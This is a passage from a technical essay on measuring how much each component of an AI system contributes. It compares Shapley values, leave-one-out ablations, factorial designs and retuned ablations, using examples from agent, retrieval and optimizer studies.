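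Defenders of the ordinary Shapley value can also answer that dividing credit always means imagining how the other components would have done alone. If nobody knows which part a team would have built first, weighting all orders equally favours none of them. The Lean study is also better placed than the explanation methods, because all eight configurations can run and the researchers ran them. The objection therefore shows that 7.0 is the wrong number for a team that will certainly keep the compiler, but not that 7.0 was miscalculated.

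The shares also depend on what counts as a component. If the agent has only the compiler and search, their Shapley values are 35.25 and 7.0 points. If the developers then install a second, identical search tool and list it separately, no configuration scores higher than before, but each search tool's share is 4.5 points and the compiler's share falls to 33.2. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about duplicated inputs.

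### Removing a part and sharing credit

*AgentSHAP* (2025) applies Shapley values to an agent's tools and suggests using them to prune unnecessary ones. In the Lean study, a team that pruned only tools with zero or negative Shapley values would mistakenly keep the drafting model, whose value is 1.2, even though removing it raises the score from 60.5 to 62. The leave-one-out figure is correct for this decision, as long as the team removes one part at a time and measures again after each removal. Once the drafting model is gone, removing search lowers the score by 0.75 points instead of 1.75, and removing the compiler lowers it by 29 instead of 24.5.

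A team following that procedure would therefore stop with the compiler and search, the configuration with the highest score, 62. Removing search lowers that score by only 0.75 points, but search also changed how the agent used its tools, which faithfulness scores don't measure. Across the 384 theorems with complete records, the agent with only the compiler called it 1,496 times. Adding search cut this by 30%, to 1,050 calls. With the drafting model also on, search cut compiler calls by 27%. Zhang and colleagues describe look-ups as the cheaper operation, but the agent made 1,726 of them to save 446 compiler calls, so search reduced the total cost of tool calls only if a look-up costs less than about a quarter of a compiler call.

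None of the four calculations measures how much damage a part does when it malfunctions rather than when it is missing. Jiang and colleagues tested a workflow in which the final agent only merged and formatted the other agents' work. This agent received very little credit under their version of the Shapley value, which they compute from the record of a single run. But when they planted errors in that agent, the whole system's score fell sharply.

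### What the baseline includes

The "none" row in the Lean study is GPT-5.2 answering once, while every other row is an agent that can take up to 24 steps. Adding any tool to this baseline therefore also adds repeated steps, so the baseline is not a matched control. An agent with the same steps but no tools might have scored higher than the baseline's 19.75 simply because it could revise its answer.

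Some conclusions depend on this row more than others. Suppose the missing agent would have scored 24.5, the same as the agent with the drafting model. The drafting model would then add nothing alone, and its Shapley value would fall from 1.2 to −0.4, so its small positive credit may be due to the loop. The average interaction between feedback and search would shrink from −11.1 to −8.8, but the two would still overlap. The interaction measured with the drafting model on, −9.75, does not depend on the baseline, and neither do the leave-one-out results.

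### How far the premise fails in practice

In some pipelines, the effects of removing individual components nearly add up to the effect of removing them all. In *Trace-to-Architecture*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) removed three components from an agent that carries out simulated science experiments: written advice, checks on its actions, and a memory. Removing them one at a time lowered performance by 20.2, 14.8 and 14.3 points, a total of 49.3, while removing all three together lowered it by 47.5. Adding each component alone to the stripped agent would have given gains totaling 43.1 points. The leave-one-out results are therefore a fairly good guide to the components' contributions in this system. The components dealt with largely different errors, which is probably why their effects nearly add up. The researchers left out any component too entangled with the rest of the agent to disable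 separately, so the ones they tested may interact less than most.

Interaction estimates vary even within a single study. *Beneath the Surface* estimated four on its banking tasks. Two were clearly negative, at −6.3 and −6.6 points, and the other two, at 0.0 and +2.1, were compatible with no interaction.

Liu offers the most direct defence of the premise that developers can assess components independently. On questions that require combining facts from several articles, a model that adds up five separate component effects accounted for 91.6% of the variance in scores across all 32 configurations. Adding terms for pairs of components made the model's predictions on held-out configurations worse.

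This conclusion is too strong, because most of the variance comes from one component, the tool interface. Configurations with it averaged 0.204 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those without it averaged 0.043. Recalculating from Liu's scores shows that this difference accounts for about 86% of the variance. The separate effects of the other four components explain only about two fifths of the rest. The additive model is therefore much less helpful than 91.6% suggests to a developer who will certainly keep the tools and is deciding whether to add planning or memory. In the same experiment, interference also made the full agent perform worse than a simpler one. Over ten repeats, the agent with tools alone averaged 0.233, while the agent with all five components averaged 0.177.

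Some of the unexplained remainder is chance error rather than interaction, however. An interaction is calculated from four scores, each with its own chance error. If those errors are independent and equally large, an interaction is about 1.4 times as uncertain as a difference between two scores. Liu reports reversals from a single run. For example, an instruction to reason step by step lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tools alone, but raised it by 0.094, to 0.254, when added to tools, planning and self-evaluation. The configuration with all four components ranked third of 32 in that run. Over ten repeats it averaged 0.170, the lowest of the eleven averages Liu lists, so at least part of the reversal was probably due to chance.

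## Experiments that test combinations of components

Zhang and colleagues ran all eight combinations of their Lean agent's three components, so they could calculate every interaction. With ten components, this full factorial design would require 1,024 configurations, compared with 11 for a leave-one-out study.

Few developers need most of the information from those 1,024 runs. Ten components form 45 pairs, so a baseline, ten main effects and 45 pairwise interactions make 56 unknowns, which 56 well-chosen configurations could in principle estimate. The other 968 runs add information about interactions among three or more components. In a 32-run experiment on five components, about half the information concerns such interactions, and the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Fractional factorial designs* describes this as probably wasteful.

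The number of combinations grows faster when each component has several options. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, studied pipelines that search a document collection before answering. Their pipeline has eight stages with two to five options each, which makes 30,720 configurations. They estimate that running them all would take more than 40,000 hours of GPU time and $600,000 in model fees.

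A factorial experiment can take less work than its number of configurations suggests, though. If developers can switch a component off by changing a setting, the work depends mainly on how many questions the system answers, and a factorial design uses every answer to estimate every main effect. Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested all 16 combinations of four features in an assistant that answers questions about long regulatory documents. With 24 questions and two language models, this took 768 runs, and each main effect compares the 384 runs that have the feature with the 384 that lack it. Measuring four leave-one-out effects with the same precision would have taken 384 runs of the full assistant and 384 of each reduced version, or 1,920 in all. The saving disappears if every configuration needs its own training run or search index.

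An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. The leave-one-out figures below come from five of Chong's 16 configurations.

| Feature | Leave-one-out | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic search (splits the question into sub-questions) | +0.26 | +0.12 |
| Completeness check (looks for missing points and searches again) | +0.24 | +0.39 |
| Table-of-contents search (loads whole sections by heading) | +0.05 | +0.18 |
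| Section expansion (adds neighbouring passages) | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Leave-one-out ranks agentic search narrowly first, but it is far too imprecise to separate the top two components. Each configuration's average has a standard error, a measure of chance error, of about 0.1, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.14. The main effects have standard errors of about 0.06 and put the completeness check well ahead. Only that check and the table-of-contents search remain statistically significant after correction for four tests.

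Jarmak accepts that factorial experiments can estimate interactions but argues that a sequence of one-factor comparisons is usually enough to find the first claim that the evidence doesn't support. That is good advice for a reviewer who doubts one claim, such as a paper's claim that its memory module improved the results, but a developer deciding which of ten components to ship has to compare combinations.

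### Fractional designs and aliasing

A fractional factorial design runs a planned share of the combinations. Suppose the company from the earlier example can afford only four of its eight configurations, and picks the retriever alone (62 correct answers), the memory alone (43), the proofreader alone (50) and all three together (70). Each component is on in two of these runs and off in the other two, so the company can compare averages. For the memory this gives

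(43 + 70)/2 − (62 + 50)/2 = 0.5.

The memory's main effect is 2.75 points in the full table, but these four runs give an estimate of 0.5. The estimate is wrong because, in these runs, the memory is on exactly when the retriever and proofreader are both on or both off. Comparing runs with and without memory therefore also compares runs where the other two match with runs where they differ, which measures their interaction. That interaction averages −4.5 points, and half of it is included in the memory's estimate, so the result is 2.75 − 2.25 = 0.5. If the company had picked the other four configurations, the interaction would have raised the estimate by 2.25 points, to 5.

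Statisticians call two effects aliased when they cannot be separated using the chosen runs. In this design, every main effect is aliased with the interaction between the other two components. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, describes this as a drawback of running half the combinations. It is acceptable if the interactions are small compared with the main effects, an assumption known as sparsity of effects. The assumption works for the retriever, whose four-run estimate of 19.5 is close to its true main effect of 20.25, but fails for the memory, whose main effect is little larger than the error.

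Larger fractions separate more effects, and statisticians grade them by resolution. A resolution IV design separates main effects from pairwise interactions but leaves the pairwise interactions aliased with one another. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* used such a design to test eight of the 16 combinations of four additions to a coding agent: document retrieval, a memory, an optional file checker, and a mandatory check before the agent can stop. On average, retrieval lowered the score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each of the other three changed it by at most 0.011.

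The researchers then tested one of the missing combinations, with everything except retrieval. Adding up the main effects predicts a score of 0.923, and the measured score was 0.911, a gap well within the variation between runs. A follow-up run like this tests a fractional design with little extra compute. However, the researchers ran the full set of eight planned combinations only on the easier tasks, where the bare agent already scored 0.910 and had little room to improve. On harder tasks, where the additions raised the score from 0.720 to about 0.78, they tried only four of the combinations and never used retrieval.

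Chong's results for all 16 configurations show how a resolution IV design, which would test only eight of them, can distort an interaction. Across all 16, the completeness check and the table-of-contents search overlap, with an average interaction of −0.24. (Chong follows a common convention of halving interactions and reports −0.12.) The eight configurations with an even number of features on would have given an estimate of −0.09, and the other eight would have given −0.39, because the interaction between the other two features, +0.15, is added to the first estimate and subtracted from the second. The overlap is uncertain even with all 16 configurations. It is the only one of the eleven interactions Chong calculated whose 95% interval excludes zero, and it shrank by about two fifths when either of two other AI judges rescored the answers.

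A resolution V design also separates the pairwise interactions from one another, provided that interactions among three or more components are negligible. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes one for five extensions to a coding agent: a permission gate, subagents, a planning mode, a to-do list and a method for compressing old context. The experiment would run 16 of the 32 combinations, just enough to estimate a baseline, five main effects and ten pairwise interactions. This leaves no configurations to check whether the larger interactions are negligible.

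Liu's study of five agent components tested all 32 combinations and shows how much that assumption can matter. Across all 32 scores, the average interaction between planning and memory is +0.018. The estimate is +0.067 from the 16 configurations with an odd number of components switched on, and −0.031 from the 16 with an even number. These estimates differ because neither half can separate the planning-memory interaction from a three-way interaction among tools, structured reasoning and reflection.

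Experimenters can also let a computer choose the runs that will estimate the desired effects most precisely, which is called a D-optimal design. Levy and colleagues planned 242 of their 30,720 configurations this way, enough to estimate the interactions between all 28 pairs of stages. They completed 167, which is too few because estimating all the pairs takes 232 parameters. Twelve runs timed out, and the researchers dropped the other 63 based on an isolated ablation, the kind of single-component test that their study was meant to check. That ablation found that one way of enriching the search index roughly doubled response time without measurably improving retrieval.

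The researchers compared the predicted gains from combining techniques with the actual gains. Three techniques that had each improved retrieval separately were predicted to improve it by 46.6% together, but a pipeline combining them improved it by only 17.2%. Across 17 combinations, the shortfall ranged from 7% to 72%, with a median of 41%. Some of the shortfall for the three techniques may be due to how the researchers chose them. They picked the techniques with the largest measured gains, and the largest of many measurements tend to be overestimates.

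### Regression on on/off indicators

Researchers often analyse these experiments with regression. Each component gets an indicator x, which is 1 when the component is on and 0 when it is off. For the company's retriever and proofreader the equation is

score = b₀ + b_R x_R + b_P x_P + b_RP x_R x_P.

Fitting the equation to the four configurations without memory gives b₀ = 40, b_R = 22, b_P = 10 and b_RP = −4. Here b_R is the retriever's effect on the bare model, the same as the add-one-in figure. If the analyst leaves out the b_RP term, the best fit gives b_R = 20, which is the retriever's average effect with and without the proofreader. Readers therefore need to know which terms the equation included to interpret b_R. (Coding the indicators as −½ and +½ makes b_R equal 20 in both cases.) Changing the equation cannot undo aliasing, because the data lack the information needed to separate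 the aliased effects.

Regression can also account for differences in difficulty between questions. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) combines different language models with different embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that it can be searched by meaning. Its regression gives each legal question its own baseline and tests whether all the interaction terms could be zero. The choice of language model had no detectable average effect on whether answers were correct, but it did affect whether they were grounded in the retrieved text. Groundedness was also the only measure with a detectable interaction between the language model and the embedding model.

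### Earlier methods from algorithm tuning

Engineers who tune algorithms faced the same problem earlier, with far more settings. In *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014) used functional ANOVA, which divides the variation in performance into shares for each setting, each pair of settings, and so on. They trained a model to predict performance from the settings, using records that an automatic tuner had already produced instead of planning special runs. To estimate the effect of a setting or pair, they averaged the model's predictions over all values of the other settings. This worked even for a machine-learning toolkit with 768 settings.

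Hutter and colleagues also applied the method to 16 combinations of a problem-solving program and a type of problem. Single settings together explained 20% to 88% of the variation in performance, and pairs explained up to 45%. These shares cover all configurations, including very bad ones. To study only improvements over the default, they counted every worse configuration as equal to the default. For the optimiser CPLEX on one set of problems, the share explained by single settings then fell from 55% to 5%, because most of the original variation came from settings that are best left at their defaults.

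*Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation* (Fawcett and Hoos, 2016) instead examines which changes account for the difference in performance between two configurations. Fawcett and Hoos started from a program's default settings and moved towards the settings an automatic tuner had found. In each round they tried every remaining change separately and kept the one that helped most. If p settings differ, this means testing up to p(p + 1)/2 configurations. For a logic solver called SPEAR, with 21 changed settings and 302 test problems, it took about 70,000 runs. Dropping clearly worse candidates early cut that to about 28,500.

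Changing only the rule SPEAR uses to pick its next variable produced 99.92% of the improvement. On the same type of problem, functional ANOVA had attributed 76% of the variation to the separate effects of all the settings combined. These percentages measure different things, because the first describes one path between two configurations and the second is an average over the whole space of settings. The path also depends on the order of the changes. Choosing the best change at each step may miss a better combination, so Fawcett and Hoos ran their analysis in both directions.

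### All 32 combinations of five agent components

Liu's study of an agent with tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection examines a similar question for language models. Each component is a block of 258 to 447 characters in the prompt. The main experiment used the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. The agent had four steps per question. The score, F1, measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1.

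The table shows the change in score that each component makes in three settings, calculated from Liu's 32 scores, together with its Shapley value.

| Component | Added to the bare model | Added to tools alone | In the full agent (leave-one-out) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.237 | – | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.080 | −0.003 | −0.029 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.104 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
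| Structured reasoning | +0.052 | −0.067 | +0.068 | +0.027 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | −0.072 | 0.000 | +0.004 |

In a single run of one experiment, removing structured reasoning from the full agent lowers the score from 0.210 to 0.142, which in a leave-one-out study would be a reason to keep it. Adding it to an agent with only tools also lowers the score, from 0.284 to 0.217, which in an add-one-in study would be a reason to reject it.

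Liu credits tools with 70% of the components' value. That matches the tools' Shapley value divided by the sum of the absolute Shapley values of all five components. The tools' value is 109% of the agent's actual gain over the bare model, 0.163. The share exceeds 100% because planning and memory have negative values.

Even that figure does not isolate what tools contribute, because the prompt for tools also contains the command the agent uses to submit its final answer, and configurations without tools lack it. Some of their very low scores, including zero for planning with memory, may reflect a failure to submit an answer in the expected form. Liu acknowledges this. A matched control would give every configuration the submission command and switch only the search tools on and off.

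Another control tested whether extra components hurt performance just by making the prompt longer. Over three seeds, agents with two real components averaged 0.198, while agents with meaningless padding of the same length averaged 0.031. With four components, the averages were 0.177 and 0.024. Liu concludes that content matters, not length. But the padded agents scored about as badly as those without tools, which suggests that the padding had replaced the tools too. In that case, the control shows only that an agent needs its tools. To test whether length causes the interference, Liu could have kept the tools and replaced the other four components with filler of equal length, about 1,160 characters.

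### Greedy selection

A developer who can't run all 32 configurations may use greedy selection, adding whichever component raises the score most and stopping when none does. On the 8B model's HotpotQA scores, greedy selection starting from tools stops immediately because every addition lowers the score. Tools alone also happened to score highest of all 32 configurations in that run.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, greedy selection failed. It again stopped at tools alone, with an accuracy of 0.220, because adding any one other component lowered the score. Adding structured reasoning and reflection together raised accuracy to 0.430, compared with 0.24 for the full agent. Working backwards from the full agent can find combinations that working forwards misses, though it isn't guaranteed to find the best one either. On the HotpotQA scores, it would remove memory, then planning,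 and stop at tools, structured reasoning and reflection, which ranked second of the 32 combinations there.

Liu also argues against greedy selection by counting violations of one of the conditions required for its usual guarantee. The condition is that a component never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. It failed in 183 of 325 comparisons (56%). This is weak evidence, because if the effects simply added up, chance error alone would produce violations in about half the comparisons. None of the 20 largest violations was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

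### The claim that effects are mainly additive

Tools account for most of the 91.6% of variance that the additive model explained in Liu's scores. Hutter and colleagues had the same problem with CPLEX, and the remedy is again to look only at configurations a developer might choose. Among the 16 configurations that include tools, adding up the effects of the other four components explains about 37% of the variance. Fitting four effects to 16 scores would explain some of the variance by chance, and the standard correction for this reduces the figure to about 14%. The rest is some mix of interactions and chance.

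### Larger and stronger models

With Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from the same family, adding planning, memory, structured reasoning or reflection to tools alone raised the score by 0.030, 0.043, 0.022 and 0.072 respectively, whereas each had lowered the smaller model's score. Tools alone fell from first place to fifteenth of 32 combinations. The full agent still scored lower than the best combination, at 0.372 against 0.441. The full agent would have scored 0.057 higher without reflection, even though reflection was the most helpful addition to tools alone. These results come from a single seed and a compressed version of the model, and Liu reports that the gap between the best combination and the full agent is not significant.

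Liu ran each of eight configurations once with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 HotpotQA questions. Those with one to five components scored between 0.395 and 0.398, with tools alone at 0.396 and the full agent at 0.398. Liu suggests that redundant components do less harm as models become more capable. The best Llama-70B configuration scored higher, so the flat scores aren't caused by reaching the top of the scale. Liu also mentions a 5% drop from adding memory to three other components, which is hard to reconcile with such a narrow range.

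### What ten seeds changed

Only the 8B model's HotpotQA experiment was repeated over ten seeds, and only for eleven of its 32 configurations. In the single run, removing memory from the full agent raised the score by 0.044, from 0.210 to 0.254. Over ten seeds, removing it lowered the average score by 0.007, from 0.177 to 0.170. A developer relying on the single run would have removed memory for a gain that does not appear in the ten-seed average.

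Those two estimates differ by 0.051, three quarters of the leave-one-out effect of structured reasoning, so the reversal described above may also be partly chance. The score for tools alone fell by the same amount, from 0.284 to 0.233. All four comparisons with tools alone use that score, so one lucky run made every addition look more harmful than it was. Liu also uses it to calculate a three-way synergy of +0.175 for tools, structured reasoning and reflection, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.35. Such an estimate combines eight scores, so it is twice as uncertain as a difference between two.

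Tools alone still scored 0.056 higher than the full agent across ten seeds. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time (p = 0.023). Of the ten configurations that Liu compared with tools alone, four did not differ significantly from it (p > 0.05). Liu also reworded the prompts in three ways. Tools alone beat the full agent with every wording, by 3% to 20%, but the rankings of six configurations were only weakly to moderately correlated between wordings (0.14 to 0.49).

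## Hyperparameters tuned for the full system

Rewording the prompts alone changed the ranking of Liu's configurations. Prompt wording is a hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose rather than one the system learns from data. Other hyperparameters include the number of passages a retriever returns and the learning rate, which controls how far each training update moves the model's weights. The third premise of the usual argument is that the developers tuned these settings equally well for the systems with and without C. In an ordinary ablation, they tune them once, for the full system.

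To include the settings in the notation, write the score as v(S, h), where h stands for the hyperparameters. Let h\* be the setting at which the full system N scores highest. An ordinary ablation keeps h\* and measures

d_fixed = v(N, h\*) − v(N without C, h\*).

A retuned ablation searches the hyperparameters again after removing C, and measures

d_retuned = v(N, h\*) − max over h of v(N without C, h).

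The first figure exceeds the second by

max over h of v(N without C, h) − v(N without C, h\*).

This amount is never negative, because the reduced system performs at least as well at its own best setting as it does at h\*. If h\* is the best setting for the full system, an ablation at fixed settings can therefore overstate C's contribution but not understate it.

The bias reverses when the developers tune the baseline instead. If h_B is the best setting for the system without C, and they add C without changing anything else, they understate C's contribution by max over h of v(N, h) − v(N, h_B). A researcher who tests a new component inside someone else's well-tuned system runs this risk. If the settings come from a third system, the error can go in either direction.

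### A gain that vanishes after retuning

Suppose the company's engineers chose to retrieve ten passages while the proofreader was in place, because it deletes the irrelevant material that extra passages bring into the drafts. They now test the system with and without the proofreader at three settings.

| Passages retrieved | With proofreader | Without proofreader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 69 | −3 |
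| 5 | 68 | 70 | −2 |
| 10 | 70 | 66 | +4 |

At ten passages the proofreader adds 4 points, as in the original ablation. Without it, the assistant does best with five passages and scores 70, the same as the full system. The retuned effect is 70 − 70 = 0, so the bias accounts for the whole apparent gain. If the engineers had tuned the assistant before the proofreader existed, they would have chosen five passages, and adding the proofreader would have appeared to lower the score by 2 points. The retuned effect always lies between the effects measured at the two fixed settings, here +4 and −2.

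The proofreader does do something at ten passages, where it repairs damage that the extra passages cause. The company can avoid that damage for free by retrieving five. (The engineers should choose the settings on one set of questions and report the scores on another. Otherwise the best of several settings will look better than it is.)

### Baselines that nobody tuned

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is an efficient way to fine-tune a language model by training small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked 64 papers on variants of LoRA and found that 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. They tuned plain LoRA and nine variants separately, and found that the best learning rate for plain LoRA was about ten times the best rate for the variant PiSSA. At their own best rates, all ten methods scored within 0.84 percentage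 points of one another on maths problems with the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Across other tasks and models with up to 13 billion parameters, the best scores were within 1–2% of one another. Earlier work had credited PiSSA with a gain of around 10% on the maths test GSM8K.

Changing a component can shift the best learning rate by changing where training starts. In classical theory, the best rate is inversely proportional to the sharpest curvature of the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Lee and colleagues found much sharper curvature at the starting points of PiSSA and two other LoRA variants than at that of plain LoRA. Those variants therefore need a lower learning rate than plain LoRA.

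Poorly tuned baselines have also inflated claims about optimizers. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into updates of its weights, and most developers of language models use one called AdamW. Papers proposing alternatives have claimed to make training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with ten alternatives. Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the training recipe for GPT-3. On a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made training with AdamW up to twice as fast, which is as large a gain as many papers had claimed for a new optimizer.

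Wen and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and tuned in three phases:

1. They took one hyperparameter at a time, tried every value on a grid while holding the others at their current best, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped, for every optimizer and six combinations of model size and amount of training text.
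2. For six more combinations, they searched only the settings whose best value had shifted with scale. AdamW had four of these, but an alternative called Muon had only one, its learning rate.
3. For the largest models, they fitted a formula to the best settings found so far and extrapolated.

They measured speed by how much text AdamW would need to reach the same loss. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best was only about 1.1 times as fast. The paper that introduced the Soap optimizer had tuned its AdamW baseline independently and claimed a speedup of 1.4 times, which was closer to the measured gain than the twofold claims were.

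Using the same settings for every optimizer also makes the comparison unfair. One such setting is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The optimizer Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

The timing of the comparison also matters. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, and as they do, the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times. A researcher who compares half-trained models to save money may therefore pick the wrong optimizer. Wen and colleagues recommend comparing models only at the end of training.

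Poor tuning is not always the main reason a published gain disappears in a fairer comparison. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) rebuilt 19 methods for combining different types of data, such as X-rays with laboratory results or speech with video, and tuned them on nine datasets. None of the methods reliably beat a simple baseline. By their count, none of the papers they surveyed included hyperparameter tuning in its evaluation.

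This resembles the LoRA result, but the researchers also corrected other faults. On a dataset of emotional speech, the published code for two of the methods tested the models on speakers who also appeared in the training data, and used the test scores to choose which version of a model to keep. Fixing both problems in that code lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 67.3% for one method and from 76.6% to 65.9% for the other. These drops came from data handling, not from tuning. The researchers also began each hyperparameter search from settings that suited their own baseline, which they acknowledge may favour it. When they tuned almost all the settings of one rival from scratch, their conclusion about it did not change.

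### Disagreements between well-tuned comparisons

In a similar study of optimizers in 2025, Semenov and colleagues found that Mars, a refinement of AdamW, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues found the opposite and attribute the disagreement largely to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Wen's used at least 400,000. Small batches make the updates noisy, which favours methods like Mars that average out the noise. The choice of batch size probably reflects hardware, since Wen's team needed large batches to make full use of its 128 chips.

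The batch sizes were more similar in the larger experiments, but the tuning differed. Semenov's team carried learning rates over from smaller models and did not tune them for some optimizers. Wen's team searched again and generally found that rates about four times as high worked better. They also tuned separate rates for two parts of the model when using Muon. This explanation comes from one side of the disagreement, which calls its investigation initial. If it is right, both rankings could be correct for the batch sizes each team used, and the tuning error would be limited to the larger experiments.

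Researchers also dispute whether the advantage of the new optimizers shrinks in larger models. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that it shrinks because researchers use the wrong settings. A thorough search for settings is impractical for large models, so the team tuned on a model with 190 million parameters and used scaling rules to convert the settings for larger ones. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a third optimizer called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team instead scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at that size.

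Small tuning errors can have such large effects because loss falls very slowly as developers add computation. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates that loss is roughly proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. A 2% difference in loss then corresponds to about a 40% difference in computation (0.02/0.05), which is the entire advantage they report.

Wen's figure of 1.1 may therefore be too low. Wen and colleagues used a formula to extrapolate settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. They checked the AdamW settings with a full search and found that the extrapolated settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best, but they report no such check for Muon or Soap. If the formula was less accurate for those two, the comparison understates their advantage. The two studies also used different training text and batch sizes, so neither refutes the other. Both found a gain well below the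 twofold claims.

### Retuning every row of an ablation table

Few ablation studies retune the hyperparameters for each version. *Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction* (Rheude, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as *Fusion or Confusion?*, did so with a model that learns to match three types of record from the same person, such as blood proteins, metabolites and medical history. The model multiplies the three together to score a match, so one unreliable record can spoil the result. The researchers added a gate that gives unreliable records less weight and has a "NULL option" for discounting all the supporting records at once.

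The researchers ran a new hyperparameter search of 50 training runs for each ablated version, because removing a part can change the best learning rate and other settings. The table shows how often the model's first choice was the correct record. The synthetic data include deliberately mismatched records, and UK Biobank is a large database of volunteers' health data.

| Version | Synthetic data | UK Biobank |
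|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.873 | 0.682 |
| Without the NULL option | 0.892 | 0.664 |
| Without the gate | 0.325 | 0.657 |
| Fixed weights instead of a gate that responds to each record | 0.238 | 0.645 |

Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gate's effect on the synthetic data, because the best version without the gate scored far below 0.87. A second version without it, trained on wrong answers chosen in a different way, reached only 0.304. The evidence on the NULL option is much weaker. Removing it raised accuracy by 0.019 on the synthetic data and lowered it by 0.018 on UK Biobank. The synthetic scores have no error bars, and the UK Biobank scores have standard errors of 0.010 and 0.013, so either difference could be due to chance.

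The searches produced quite different settings. For UK Biobank, the version without the NULL option had a learning rate 2.7 times as high as the full model's, and its gate had 264 million parameters instead of 132 million. These two versions therefore differ in size as well as in the missing option, so retuning can undo a matched control. Because the researchers report only retuned scores, the table does not show how much reusing the full model's settings would have distorted the results.

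Equal tuning is also hard to define. The gated model has four settings to search that the plain one lacks, such as the strength of the gate, so the same number of runs covers its possible settings less thoroughly. But Rheude and colleagues gave each method in their main comparison 100 runs. The full model's UK Biobank score is the same in that comparison and in the ablation table, so the full model may have had twice as many runs as the versions with parts removed.

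### Gains that tuning does not explain

Some improvements are far too large for tuning to explain. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the best published models from 20 scientific benchmarks and asked them to improve the scores, with eight GPUs and 12 hours for each attempt. On six benchmarks, the researchers also ran a restricted version in which the agent, Claude Opus 4.6, could search the existing hyperparameters with standard tuning software but could not change the model's structure or training objective.

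| Benchmark | Had the original authors tuned the model? | Improvement, unrestricted agent (mean of four runs) | Improvement, tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | no | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | no | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| ATAT (astronomical events) | yes | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | yes | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | yes | 45.9% | 4.3% |
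| PFDelta (power grids) | yes | 47.9% | 4.6% |

Tuning alone recovered a little under half of the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, and about a tenth on the last three benchmarks. The gain on ATAT is too small to divide up. Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the gain over an original model that has had its own hyperparameter search. On Mars-Bench, about 42 of the 46 points remain. Much of that gain came from replacing the network that detects cone-shaped landforms with a more suitable one. On PFDelta, the agent rewrote the training objective to include the quantity the benchmark measures.

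The two benchmarks where tuning recovered almost half of the gain are also the two where the model had not originally been tuned. The shares differ mainly because the structural changes added much more on the last three benchmarks. Tuning alone improved results no more on the first two than on Mars-Bench and PFDelta, so there is little sign that it had more left to offer there. With one tuning-only result per benchmark, the pattern is only suggestive.

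Except for ATAT, tuning changed the scores by 1.4% to 4.6%. An error of that size would barely affect a gain of 46%, but it could create or erase an effect as small as the proofreader's 4 points. The LoRA variants are also small modifications of one method, which may be why so little of their advantage remained. Fixed-setting ablations are therefore least reliable for small refinements.

### When retuning is worth its cost

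The main objection to retuned ablations is their cost. If each version gets a search of 50 runs, a leave-one-out study of five components needs 300 runs instead of six. At the puzzle-solving pipeline's $2,400 per run, that would cost $720,000. Even Rheude and colleagues did not retune their ablations on their largest dataset, of 486,400 people, because they considered retuning computationally prohibitive.

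Developers can reduce the work of tuning by searching only the settings that matter, and by searching on a small model before converting the results for a larger one. The optimizer studies used both methods, though their disagreement over Muon shows that the conversion can introduce a bias. The first method is safer for pipelines. The company could retune only the number of passages and the prompt that mentions the proofreader.

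Some ablations need no retuning because the bias runs in only one direction. If the current settings are the best ones for the full system, the drop at those settings is the most the component can contribute. Suppose repeated tests show that removing the memory costs 1 point, which is within the company's 2-point limit. Retuning can only reduce that loss, so the company can delete the memory without a search, as far as this score is concerned. It needs the search before concluding from a large drop that a component is necessary. Even then, a partial search can be enough, because each better setting found for the reduced system lowers the estimate of the component's contribution. In the proofreader example, a single trial with five passages removes the whole effect.

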